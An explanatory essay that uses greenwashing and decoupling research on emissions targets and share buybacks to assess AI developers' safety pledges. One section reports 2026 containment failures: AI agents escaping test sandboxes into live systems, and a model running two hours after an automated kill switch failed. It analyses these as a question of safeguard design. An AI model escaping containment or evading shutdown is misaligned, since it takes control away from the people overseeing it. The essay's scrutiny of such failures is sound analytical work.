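# What greenwashing and corporate sustainability reporting teach about reading AI safety pledges

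## Environmental pledges and AI safety pledges

A corporate pledge is a company's public promise to act, or refrain from acting, in a way the law does not require. Large companies have made such pledges about pollution, energy and greenhouse gases for decades. Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made pledges about safety. They have promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, to guard them against theft and, in some cases, to hold back a model whose risks they cannot control. Researchers have had a long time to compare environmental pledges with what companies later did, but the record on AI pledges is little more than three years old.

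### Emissions targets and how companies report on them

Most large companies publish a yearly sustainability report on their environmental and social conduct, either alongside their financial accounts or within them. The report usually gives the company's greenhouse gas emissions and any target for reducing them. Amin (2026) notes in *Are big companies doing enough to meet climate goals?* that both voluntary schemes and regulation drive this reporting, and that companies often release the figures with too little context for readers to interpret them. Laws that require a company to report its emissions usually don't require it to set a target, so a target can still be a pledge even where reporting is compulsory.

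A company can pledge to reduce its total emissions (an absolute target) or its emissions per unit of what it produces or earns (an intensity target). Suppose a cement maker emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in making 20 million tonnes of cement, or 0.5 tonnes per tonne of cement. It pledges to cut this intensity by 20%, to 0.4 tonnes, and keeps the pledge. If its output has meanwhile grown to 30 million tonnes, it now emits 12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 20% more than before.

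A reader also has to know which emissions the company is counting. Companies sort them into three "scopes", which The Conference Board's *Emission Impossible*, a study of climate goals at US public companies, sets out by source:

- Scope 1 covers direct emissions from things the company owns or controls, such as its vehicles and factories.
- Scope 2 covers the emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that it buys.
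- Scope 3 covers everything else in the value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product. For a car maker that includes the fuel its customers burn.

The method of counting matters even within one scope. A company can calculate its Scope 2 emissions from the average mix of the local grid (the location-based method) or from the power contracts it has signed (the market-based method). Under the market-based method, a contract for wind power lowers the total. The Conference Board found that median Scope 2 emissions among the large US companies in the S&P 500 fell about 39% from 2021 to 2025 by the location-based method and about 59% by the market-based method.

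Companies have the least control over Scope 3 emissions and the weakest data on them, and many leave them out of their targets. About 82% of S&P 500 companies disclose Scope 3 emissions, but only 33% have an explicit target for reducing them.

A net-zero target is a pledge to cut emissions and offset the rest, so that net emissions reach zero by a stated year. Offsetting means paying to cut emissions elsewhere or to remove carbon from the air, for instance by planting trees. The idea of net zero came from climate science and entered international policy in the decade before 2018. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) dates the surge of pledges by countries and companies to the four years after 2018, the year the UN's climate science panel published its report on 1.5°C of warming.

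Intermediaries between companies and the readers of their reports include CDP and ESG rating agencies. CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a non-profit that runs a platform where companies fill in a standard questionnaire each year at the request of investors and large customers. CDP then grades the answers. ESG rating agencies, such as MSCI and Sustainalytics, score companies on environmental, social and governance matters and sell the scores to investors. These scores often measure how well a company manages risks to its own business, so a company with high emissions can still score well.

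The third is a validator, the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks whether a company's target is in line with climate science and the goals of the Paris Agreement. Its public list, the *Target dashboard*, includes both companies whose targets SBTi has validated and companies that have only committed to developing targets, which SBTi has yet to examine. Validation covers the design of a target, not whether the company later meets it.

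Counts of companies with net-zero targets vary with who is counting and what they include. Net Zero Tracker, a project of four research groups, follows 1,957 of the world's largest listed companies. Its *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026), published in November 2026, reports that 1,246 of them, or 64%, had a net-zero target, up from 417 in 2020. Straub and colleagues counted 1,245 a year earlier, so growth has stopped for now. A series by Simon Dietz and Nikolaus Hastreiter, reproduced in Klement's *About those net zero targets*, starts earlier and shows how sudden the rise was. At the end of 2019, 70 of roughly 2,000 large companies had a long-term net-zero target, and five years later more than 1,200 did. Among the companies that Net Zero Tracker follows, 51% of those in the United States have a net-zero target, compared with 28% in China.

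SBTi's totals are higher because it also validates smaller companies and nearer-term targets. The number of companies with SBTi-validated targets passed 10,000 in January 2026 (SBTi, 2026). At the end of 2025 there were 9,764, of which just over 2,300 had net-zero targets, according to *Företagens klimatmål ökar* in the Swedish trade publication Miljö & Utveckling.

The pledges counted in these totals differ widely in content. *Just under two thirds of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026), a Sustainability Online news report on the November stocktake, reports that 93% of company targets cover Scopes 1 and 2, while 48% fully cover Scope 3 and another 24% cover part of it. Net Zero Tracker also checks each target against seven minimum integrity criteria, which concern matters such as interim goals, coverage of all emissions, openness about carbon credits and regular progress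 reports. In 2026, 78% of the companies with net-zero targets had a plan for meeting them, and 11% met all seven criteria.

### Safety pledges by AI developers since 2023

AI developers have made their pledges in two ways: jointly, at events that governments convened, and singly, in policies of their own.

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint pledge, a set of eight promises listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Among other things, they promised to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and all that a thief would need to run it) and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined that September. The promises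 were to hold until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Researchers have since scored the companies on how far they complied.

Companies began publishing their own safety frameworks in the same year. These are policies in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with building biological weapons, and promises specific safeguards if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Several developers have since rewritten theirs.

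Also in May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Companies that signed promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The signatories included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu.ai in China. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from Paris during that summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 and an updated one from DeepMind.

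The most recent joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the term President Trump uses for AI). Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia promised internal controls on their most capable models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee all of this, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for some of the steps, the earliest being 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

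Wildeford sees the company policies and the joint commitments as stages of one process. Firms write their own rules, governments gather those rules into shared goals, the workable ones become normal industry practice, and legislators may then write them into law. He compares this with aviation, where airlines voluntarily adopted technical standards and federal regulators later built on them.

### The parts of a pledge

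The Conference Board observes that the phrase "climate target" can cover a broad aspiration or a commitment that specifies the emissions covered, the size of the reduction, the baseline and the deadline. AI pledges vary in the same way. It helps to break any pledge into six elements: who will act, what they will do, how anyone would measure it, by when, under what condition, and what happens if they fail.

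The table does this for two pledges. In the first, which is invented but typical, a manufacturer pledges to cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 40% from their 2020 level by 2030. The second is a promise the Seoul signatories made about the contents of their safety frameworks. Each company pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below thresholds set in advance.

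| Part | Emissions target | Safety-framework promise |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The manufacturer and the plants it controls | Each company that signed |
| Act | Cut emissions by 40% | Refrain from developing or deploying the model |
| Measure | Tonnes of greenhouse gas, Scopes 1 and 2, against 2020 | Risk thresholds that the company defines |
| Deadline | End of 2030 | None; the promise applies whenever a model reaches a threshold |
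| Condition | None | Safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold |
| Consequence of failure | None stated | None stated |

Each row leaves room for interpretation. If the manufacturer sells a coal-fired plant, its own emissions fall even though the new owner keeps burning coal. Whether that counts toward the pledge depends on how the company has defined the actor. The 2020 baseline matters too, because a 40% cut is easier if emissions were unusually high that year and harder if a factory was shut down. But once the company has fixed these points, anyone with its emissions figures can check in 2031 whether it kept the pledge.

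The safety promise has no such date. A company has to act only if a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards fall short. Until then, a company that would honour the promise and one that would not both release models as usual, so an outsider cannot tell them apart by their releases. The company also sets the thresholds, with input from governments and others, and itself assesses whether a model has crossed one, though it should consider outside evaluations as appropriate. The signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly.

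Some AI pledges are easier to check. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit, so anyone could check by that date whether they had done so. The Accord's signatories have also set a checkable deadline, pledging to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, although they have not agreed on a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

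### What an outsider wants to know

An outsider reading a company's published pledge, such as an investor, regulator, customer or prospective employee, already has some idea of how the company would behave without it. They need to know how much the pledge should change that expectation.

The strength of a pledge as evidence that a company will act depends on how much more common pledges are among companies that will act than among those that will not. Suppose that fifty of a hundred companies will cut their emissions substantially over the next five years. Someone who knows only this should give any one of them a 50% chance of doing so. If forty of the fifty that will cut have published a target, and ten of the fifty that will not, then forty of the fifty companies with targets will cut, and learning that a company has a target should raise the estimate to 80%. If forty companies in each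 group had published one, the estimate should stay at 50%, however sincere the targets sounded.

To estimate numbers like these, a researcher needs many companies, some with pledges and some without, and a record of what both groups did afterwards. Such data is not yet available for the AI industry. Fifteen companies had joined the White House commitments by September 2023, and six signed the Accord of 2026. Many of their promises depend on conditions that outsiders cannot easily observe.

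Researchers have far more data on environmental pledges than on AI safety pledges. Thousands of companies have set emissions targets, others of similar size in the same industries have not, and both groups often report their annual emissions in tonnes. In July 2026 Net Zero Tracker released a record of net-zero targets going back to 2015 for more than 4,000 countries, regions, cities and companies, so researchers can also see how the pledges changed. Most corporate net-zero targets are due between 2040 and 2050, so researchers can't learn much from their results yet. But companies were setting shorter-term emissions targets well before net-zero targets became common, and many of those were due in 2020 or 2025, dates that have now passed.

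## Greenwashing and the two kinds of decoupling

Researchers use two main concepts for the gap between a company's words and its record. Greenwashing is communication that makes a company's environmental conduct look better than it is. Decoupling is a gap inside the organisation, either between a policy and what people there do, or between what they do and what the policy was meant to achieve. Greenwashing and decoupling can occur separately, since a company can greenwash without having a policy to break, or neglect a policy that outsiders have never heard of.

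### Definitions of greenwashing

Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, define greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about that performance. They call companies that perform well "green" and those that perform badly "brown", and either kind may be vocal or silent. Only vocal brown companies are greenwashing. A silent brown company can therefore become a greenwasher by starting to advertise its environmental work, and a vocal green company can become one by continuing to advertise after its performance declines.

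A researcher can apply this definition by measuring performance and communication, but it leaves open whether the communication is accurate. Suppose a steelmaker with high emissions truthfully announces that it has cut them by 5%, and states its remaining emissions alongside the cut. The steelmaker fits the definition because it has a poor record and speaks positively about it, yet its readers form correct beliefs. Elsewhere in the same article, Delmas and Burbano describe greenwashing as misleading consumers, which the steelmaker has not done.

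Montgomery, Lyon and Barg (2023), in *No End in Sight?*, a review of research since 2015, make the misleading effect the whole of the definition. For them greenwashing is any communication that leads people to think too well of an organisation's environmental performance, practices or products. The audience can be investors, regulators or employees as well as consumers. The two definitions agree on the obvious cases and part on others:

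| Company | Poor record plus positive communication | Misleading communication |
|---|---|---|
| High emissions, claims to be clean | Greenwashing | Greenwashing |
| High emissions, reports a small cut accurately and in context | Greenwashing | Not greenwashing |
| Low emissions, exaggerates how low | Not greenwashing | Greenwashing |
| High emissions, stays silent | Not greenwashing | Not greenwashing |

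Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, though *After greenwashing* (Bowen, 2014) found that academics had increasingly been using the term only for deliberate conduct. The broader meaning is more useful to someone deciding how far to rely on a pledge, because a false impression misleads the reader whether or not anyone planned it.

Much greenwashing contains no false statement. Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash* models it as selective disclosure, in which a company publishes the good facts about itself and withholds the bad ones. In the model, an activist may audit the company and penalise the omission. Western University's *Western report shows how to combat corporate greenwashing* (2023) summarises a report from the same year by Montgomery, Lyon and two colleagues, which describes a range from slight exaggeration through vagueness and distraction to outright falsehood.

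Greenwashing appears more or less common depending on how much of this range a researcher includes. In 2008 and 2009, the marketing firm TerraChoice found at least one of its "seven sins of greenwashing" in over 95% of the products it surveyed. Those sins include vague wording and missing proof as well as false claims, so the figure is not the share of products with false claims. In *Defining Greenwashing*, Spaniol, Danilova-Jensen and colleagues (2024) blame the lack of a shared working definition for fragmented research and inconsistent enforcement.

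Greenwashing is also easy to confuse with other ways of falling short. Consider again the manufacturer that pledges to cut its emissions by 40% by 2030.

- **An honest miss.** The manufacturer pays for the work, reports its emissions every year and reaches only 31%, because a new power line arrives late. It has broken its pledge, but anyone who followed its reports knew where it stood.
- **An over-ambitious goal.** The plan depends on a furnace that nobody has yet built at full scale. If the company explains this, readers can discount the target accordingly. If it presents the target as a settled plan, it misleads them, even if its managers sincerely hope to succeed.
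- **A false statement of fact.** In 2027 the company reports a cut of 25% when its own meters show 10%. An auditor can establish this without waiting for 2030. The figure misleads readers whether it is a lie or an error.

Delmas and Burbano give an example of a false statement. Ten LG refrigerator models carried the label of Energy Star, a government-backed efficiency programme, although the energy figures on them were wrong and they did not meet the standard.

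Pledges are harder to judge than labels because they concern the future. Montgomery and colleagues coined "futurewashing" for misleading pledges, with net-zero targets as their main example. When a company promises net zero by 2050, nobody can yet call the promise true or false. It can still mislead people about what the company intends and what it is doing now. An outsider needs to know what happens inside the company after the announcement to judge whether it does.

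### Policies that nobody carries out

The theory of decoupling goes back to a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who had studied schools. Governments and communities expected schools to have certain standards and procedures. The schools adopted them, but teaching and administration went on much as before.

According to the summary in Westphal and Zajac's *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), Meyer and Rowan's explanation is that a formal policy earns an organisation legitimacy, meaning that the outsiders whose support it needs accept it as properly run. Changing the daily work, however, costs money, disrupts routines and ties the organisation to demands that may change. An organisation that adopts the policy without changing the work gets the approval and keeps its flexibility. This can happen without a plan to deceive, if one department writes the policy and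 no one gives the others a reason to follow it.

Organizations are often rewarded just for adopting a commitment. According to research reviewed by Montgomery and colleagues, mutual funds that signed the UN's Principles for Responsible Investment attracted more money but did not improve the environmental and social performance of the companies they held.

This is policy-practice decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. Westphal and Zajac measured it in share buybacks, where a company buys its own shares from investors. In the late 1980s American investors were pressing managers to show that they served shareholders, and a buyback plan was one way to do so. The board approves a number of shares to buy but sets no dates, and the company may buy a small fraction of that number or none.

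Westphal and Zajac's sample covered 412 large and medium-sized US companies. Between September 1986 and December 1990, these companies adopted 544 plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Over the five years after adopting a plan, companies bought an average of 9% of the shares available for purchase under it each year. Westphal and Zajac also found that, on average, 57% of the shares authorised under the companies' earlier plans had gone unbought.

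They also found that companies bought back fewer shares when the chief executive had more power over the board, which they measured by such things as relative tenure, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, and whether the same person also chaired the board. They reasoned that managers would rather keep control of the cash that a buyback spends. Companies also bought less if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left buyback plans unfulfilled. Westphal and Zajac had earlier studied long-term incentive plans, which promise executives shares to tie their pay to results, and found that 54% of the plans never led to any grants. Companies that had neglected an incentive plan went on to buy back fewer shares.

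These effects were statistically detectable but small. In the main model, a rise of about one standard deviation in the chief executive's power was associated with a drop of 0.4 percentage points in the yearly purchase rate, compared with an average rate of 9%. The study gives stronger evidence that plans often went unfulfilled than that boardroom power was the main reason.

An unfinished buyback can also have an innocent explanation. The company may need the cash for a lawsuit or a price war, or the announcement alone may have achieved its aim. Jacobsen, a researcher quoted in SMU's *Why Do Some Firms Announce Stock Buybacks But Not Follow Through?* (2015), argues that popular companies cannot attract more attention by announcing a buyback, so if their shares are undervalued they have to buy to convince investors. A neglected company may need only the attention. A study of more than 7,600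 programmes announced between 1980 and 2000, described in a University of Illinois news release, found that companies showing signs of financial distress were less likely to follow through. Such companies have more reason to bluff but also less money to spend, so the finding is consistent with either bluffing or a shortage of cash.

Decoupling of this kind is easier when outsiders can't see what companies actually do. From January 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to report each quarter how many of their own shares they had bought. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) followed the 365 buyback programmes announced that year and found that companies were more likely to complete them than before. The direction of the change is what the theory predicts, but comparing two periods can't rule out other causes, such as a change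 in the stock market.

### Policies that are followed and still miss their purpose

Closer monitoring does not guarantee that a policy works. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, describe how growing control and evaluation push organisations to implement policies they first adopted for show. Staff then do what the policy requires, but it may still not produce the intended result, a problem called means-ends decoupling.

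Bromley and Powell (2012) introduced the distinction in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* and argued that means-ends decoupling had become the more common and more consequential form. It is especially common where it is hard to tell whether an activity serves its purpose. A company that can't measure its effect on a river can still train more inspectors, count their inspections and publish the total. Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to become more complicated internally, continually reform themselves and divert resources from their core goals.

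LEED, for example, is a certification scheme that awards points to buildings for green features. Research that Montgomery and colleagues review found that companies could collect points without achieving the scheme's goal of reducing emissions. Such a company has met the scheme's requirements and its certificate is genuine, but a tenant or investor who takes the certificate as a sign of lower emissions is wrong.

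ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems, can produce either kind of gap. It certifies that a company has procedures for managing its environmental effects, but does not require any particular level of emissions. Several studies in the same review found that companies used the certificate symbolically, with few emissions reductions and no positive effect on environmental measures. In policy-practice decoupling, a factory might write its manual for the auditor and ignore it between visits. In means-ends decoupling, it might follow every procedure without reducing its emissions. Either way, the factory has a certificate and flat emissions, so an outsider needs evidence about what the staff did to tell which kind of decoupling occurred.

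The distinction can be hard to draw even with such evidence. Jabbouri and colleagues count the British police's adoption of part-time working as a means-ends case, because the number of part-time posts rose only marginally. If commanders did not offer the posts, the case looks more like a policy nobody carried out. They also include a research consortium whose partners committed substantial resources to a project and did not reach its goal. Research projects often fail, and if every funded failure counts as decoupling, the concept explains very little. It is more useful when an organisation keeps following a policy, and gaining credit for it, although the policy does not achieve its purpose.

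### Practice without a formal policy

Organisations can also do more than they promise. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, studied community policing at US law enforcement agencies. The public can see this work, so an agency gains little by pretending to do it. He argues that organisations may avoid writing formal policies for such visible practices because a policy raises expectations and makes the practice harder to change or abandon. Agencies that used community policing more were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but this link was weaker where agencies faced competing outside pressures. Desai found no support for the idea that powerful stakeholders could push agencies to adopt policies more aggressively as the practice spread.

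Companies sometimes also keep quiet about good environmental conduct. Montgomery and colleagues report that some California wineries played down their organic methods because buyers had long considered organic wine inferior.

This complicates the comparison between companies with and without pledges, because a pledge is weaker evidence of conduct if some of the silent companies are also doing the work. The lack of a pledge is weak evidence that a company does nothing, though it leaves the company freer to stop. For example, for about two years most major AI developers voluntarily let government bodies test their models shortly before or after release. But in September 2026, Anthropic said it would not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Fladgate.

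### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to lead its work on keeping AI systems far more capable than people under human control. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this problem over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune magazine then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests.

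Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already replied to Leike, agreeing that the company had "a lot more to do" and saying it was committed to doing it. In that reply, he did not say whether the company had fallen short of the 20%.

If Fortune's sources were right, this was policy-practice decoupling, because the company announced a resource that its managers did not release, much like an incentive plan under which nobody receives shares. But the reporting does not quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI pledged the computing power to a research problem, so work by other teams could count towards the total. OpenAI did not publish the size of its computing stock in July 2023 or a schedule for using the 20%. Outsiders therefore had to rely on former employees and anonymous sources, although the company could have settled the question by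 publishing one figure a year.

### The containment failures of 2026

The second AI case is harder to classify. AI agents are systems that can run code and take other actions on their own. Developers test them in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them away from outside systems. Fladgate reports that in September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed containment failures, and that in some cases agents had reached live systems. All four companies had meant to keep their agents inside, so the failure occurred somewhere between the intention and the result.

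One possible explanation is non-implementation, where the developer's rules required a barrier but its engineers left it out, set it up wrongly or switched it off to save time. Evidence for this would be in the test's configuration and in any exceptions that managers had approved. A wrong setting that nobody noticed is a mistake, but it is policy-practice decoupling if staff routinely skipped the required checks and managers let them.

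Another possibility is that engineers built everything the policy required and the agents still got around it. The policy would then have failed to achieve its purpose despite being carried out, like a LEED point that leaves emissions unchanged. An investigator would need to show that the safeguards were in place and working as designed, and that agents still escaped repeatedly by routes the design did not cover.

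A third possibility is that the safeguard simply failed. Even sound safeguards sometimes break. If the developer finds the fault, repairs it and sees no more escapes, the failure was an accident, and neither kind of decoupling is needed to explain it.

How to classify a safeguard's failure depends on how the safeguard was tested. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The developer had a switch in place, so it had done more than promise one. If the developer's rules required regular tests of the switch and nobody ran them, this was non-implementation. If the switch had passed its tests, but the tests bore little resemblance to the conditions in which it was needed, the means were ineffective. If it had passed realistic tests and then failed because of a rare fault, this was a plain failure, with the engineers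 serving as the backup.

The pattern across the industry suggests ineffective means. Four developers with separate staff and systems confirmed the same sort of failure within weeks of each other, which would be an odd coincidence if each were an isolated accident. But carelessness at all four could produce the same pattern, and the incidents may differ in kind. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds, but these ranged from escapes to agents prompting themselves. Without the total number of test runs, nobody can say how often containment fails.

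An inspector who compares a developer's conduct with its written safety policy will catch non-implementation. If the developer follows an inadequate policy, it will pass the inspection and its agents will still escape containment. The inspector can discover this only by testing whether containment holds.

### Gaps that close over time

Some scholars think a gap between words and conduct is not always a fault. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue that companies can improve through "aspirational talk", statements of ideals that they do not yet live up to. Once a company has announced an ideal, its employees can appeal to it in internal arguments and critics can hold the company to it. If the public punishes every shortfall as hypocrisy, companies will learn to promise only what they already do.

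This has some support. Montgomery and colleagues describe a "recoupling" of claims and behaviour, in which companies that began by greenwashing come under pressure to improve as expectations of transparency rise. Jabbouri and colleagues describe a similar path from symbolic adoption to real implementation. In both accounts, though, outside pressure causes much of the improvement.

There is also evidence that gaps persist. Westphal and Zajac found that companies that had neglected one policy were more likely to neglect a later one. In a separate study, they found no sign that the stock market had learned to discount buyback announcements. When investors keep rewarding the announcement, a company has little reason to close the gap. Research reviewed by Montgomery and colleagues also found companies repeating the same wording about their future commitments year after year, even in top-rated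 sustainability reports.

The wording of a pledge is a poor guide to which path a company is on. Montgomery and colleagues describe two studies with conflicting results. One, based on 119 interviews at 12 companies, suggests that companies that deliver on their goals use more complex language than those that only claim to pursue them. The other, of more than 1,500 companies reporting to CDP, found that companies with bad news to disclose wrote less clearly.

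Changes in conduct are better evidence. If a pledge is improving practice, the gap between the two should narrow over the years, and the company should commit money and staff well before the deadline. When someone exposes a shortfall, the company should improve its conduct without changing the promise. A company whose promise is for show will leave the gap open or close it by lowering the target. An observer has to decide in advance how much progress to expect and by when, because otherwise a company can describe any gap, however old, as an aspiration.

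OpenAI's 20% promise would look aspirational if the share of computing power going to this research had risen after July 2023, even if still short of the target. Fortune's account of refused requests suggests that it did not rise, but only OpenAI's allocation records could show whether other teams made up the difference. A fall in escapes per thousand comparable test runs would be a sign that containment was improving, provided that escapes were counted the same way each time and the agents were at least as capable as those that got out in 2026.

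## Three ways a pledge can predict conduct

The claim that pledges predict conduct can mean that companies keep their pledges (fulfilment), that companies that make pledges already differed from those that don't (selection), or that making a pledge changes how a company behaves (effect). Each can be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

Suppose each company in one group sets a target to cut its emissions by 15% over five years and then cuts them by 20%. Companies of similar size without targets cut theirs by 8%. Without their targets, the companies in the first group would still have cut 17%, because they had already ordered more efficient equipment. They all fulfilled their pledges, but they would have cut more than 15% anyway. Of the 12-point gap between the groups, selection accounts for 9 points and the effect of the targets for 3.

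An investor who wants to know which companies will cut emissions most can use the whole gap, whatever its cause. A government that wants to persuade more companies to set targets should expect an effect closer to 3 points, because a target doesn't give a company the equipment that the others had already ordered.

Selection alone can therefore make a pledge useful evidence. If the targets in this example had no effect, the companies with targets would still cut 17% and the others 8%. A company can also keep a pledge without changing what it does. For example, an AI developer might promise to continue testing whether each new model could help with biological weapons. That promise has an effect only if the developer would otherwise have dropped or weakened the tests, for instance to release a model sooner.

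### How many companies met their 2020 targets

Before 2020, too few corporate emissions targets had ended for researchers to study their outcomes in large numbers. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu used companies' answers to CDP to follow targets that ended in 2020. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions. This left 1,041 companies, whose direct emissions made up about 5% of the world total. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

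A target counted as achieved if the company's last report on it listed it as 100% complete or achieved. It counted as failed if the company reported in 2021 that it had fallen short, and as "disappeared" if the company stopped mentioning it before 2021 without meeting it. The sample excludes companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
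| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

The success rate is 88% (633 of 721 companies) if the 320 are left out, and 61% (633 of 1,041) if they are counted as misses.

Jiang and colleagues could check some of the missing outcomes. For companies that had dropped an absolute Scope 1 or 2 target but still reported their emissions, they compared 2020 emissions with the target and found that 63.2% would have missed it. They could not do the same for intensity targets because they lacked the output or revenue figures those targets use. If the 63.2% miss rate held for all 320 companies, about 118 would have met their targets, and the overall success rate would be 72%. That is only a rough guess, since companies with intensity targets may have done better or worse.

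An outsider can also learn a lot from a company's silence. Among companies that reported a final outcome, 12% had failed, but the share was about five times as high among the silent companies that Jiang and colleagues could check.

The companies that went silent had not always failed, however. Some had replaced the 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year. As a group, the companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as those that achieved theirs, although they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020. Revising targets is also common. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, found that 83% of the large US companies with targets had revised one before it fell due.

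The count of 633 is probably too high, because companies reported their own progress and a company that achieved one target while another disappeared counts as a success. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with failed targets had cut their emissions less than those with achieved ones, so the self-reports carry some information. But they also found that 57% of companies in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure achieved their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere, and that most of the difference came from disappearing targets. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under closer scrutiny may prefer dropping a target to missing it, or that companies under looser scrutiny may report successes less reliably.

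The sample also includes only companies that chose to answer CDP. Aldy and colleagues compared CDP's data with a database they built from the published reports of nearly 3,000 US companies. CDP's data covered most of the companies with targets in the early 2010s, but fewer than half by 2023. This is a modest problem for a study of 2020 targets, but it would be a larger one if the study were repeated with 2030 targets.

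Knowing which targets companies tend to meet would help an outsider. Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025), in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, summarise two earlier findings. Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016) found that companies with harder targets completed a higher share of them. Dahlmann, Branicki and Brammer (2019) found significant emissions cuts at companies whose targets were absolute, more ambitious or longer-running. Jiang and colleagues, however, found no link between a target's ambition and failure to meet it.

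A demanding target is therefore not a warning sign in itself. Psychologists who study goal-setting would say that hard goals draw out more effort. But a company that already expects steep cuts can also announce a steep target with little risk, as Sun and colleagues point out, and the target will then seem to have caused the success.

### Rewards for announcing and silence about missing

The companies in Jiang and colleagues' sample seldom publicised their failures. Twelve issued press releases about the outcome of a 2020 target, and all twelve had achieved it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed a target. Companies acknowledged the miss in only 26 of those reports, and used plain words such as "failed" or "missed" in 16 of the 26.

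Journalists covered the outcomes of 48 companies that had achieved their targets and only 3 that had failed: FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. All three had admitted the failure in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no coverage of targets that had disappeared.

They then looked for penalties for failure. They used difference-in-differences, comparing how outcomes changed between earlier years and 2021 for companies that failed and companies that succeeded. They found no significant effect on media sentiment, environmental scores from two rating agencies or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Share prices did not react significantly either. By contrast, accounting researchers have linked missed profit targets to falling share prices, smaller bonuses for chief executives and worse press.

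After companies announced targets, media sentiment toward them and their environmental scores improved significantly, but their share prices did not. Journalists covered the announcements of 89 companies but only 51 outcomes.

Jiang and colleagues had only 88 failures to study, so they could have overlooked a small penalty. They did find one exception, a lower score from the rating agency MSCI for companies that had missed unambitious targets. In the 12 trading days around the news of their failures, Kraft Heinz's shares fell about 5.8% and FedEx's about 4.2% relative to the returns expected from the wider market's movements. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. These two cases are weak evidence that investors may respond when they hear about a failure. If so, a company can avoid that response by quietly dropping a target instead of admitting that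 it missed it.

Fear of punishment is unlikely to be the main reason most companies met their targets, since few people would have noticed a failure. The companies may have cared about the goal for other reasons, or chosen targets they were going to reach anyway.

### Targets that match what would have happened anyway

To measure a target's effect, a researcher has to compare a company's emissions with the counterfactual, which is what they would have been without the target. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and Aldy and colleagues use the cost of cutting emissions to show how easily it can mislead.

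Suppose a manufacturer emits 100 units of carbon dioxide a year if it makes no effort to cut them. It makes the cheapest cuts first, and each further cut costs more. The tenth unit costs $10 to remove, the thirtieth $30 and the last $100. If the government charges $30 for every unit emitted, the manufacturer saves money by making every cut that costs less than the charge. It removes 30 units and emits 70.

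Now suppose the manufacturer announces a voluntary target of a 30% cut. It will keep the pledge and can truthfully report a success, but the carbon price will have caused the entire cut.

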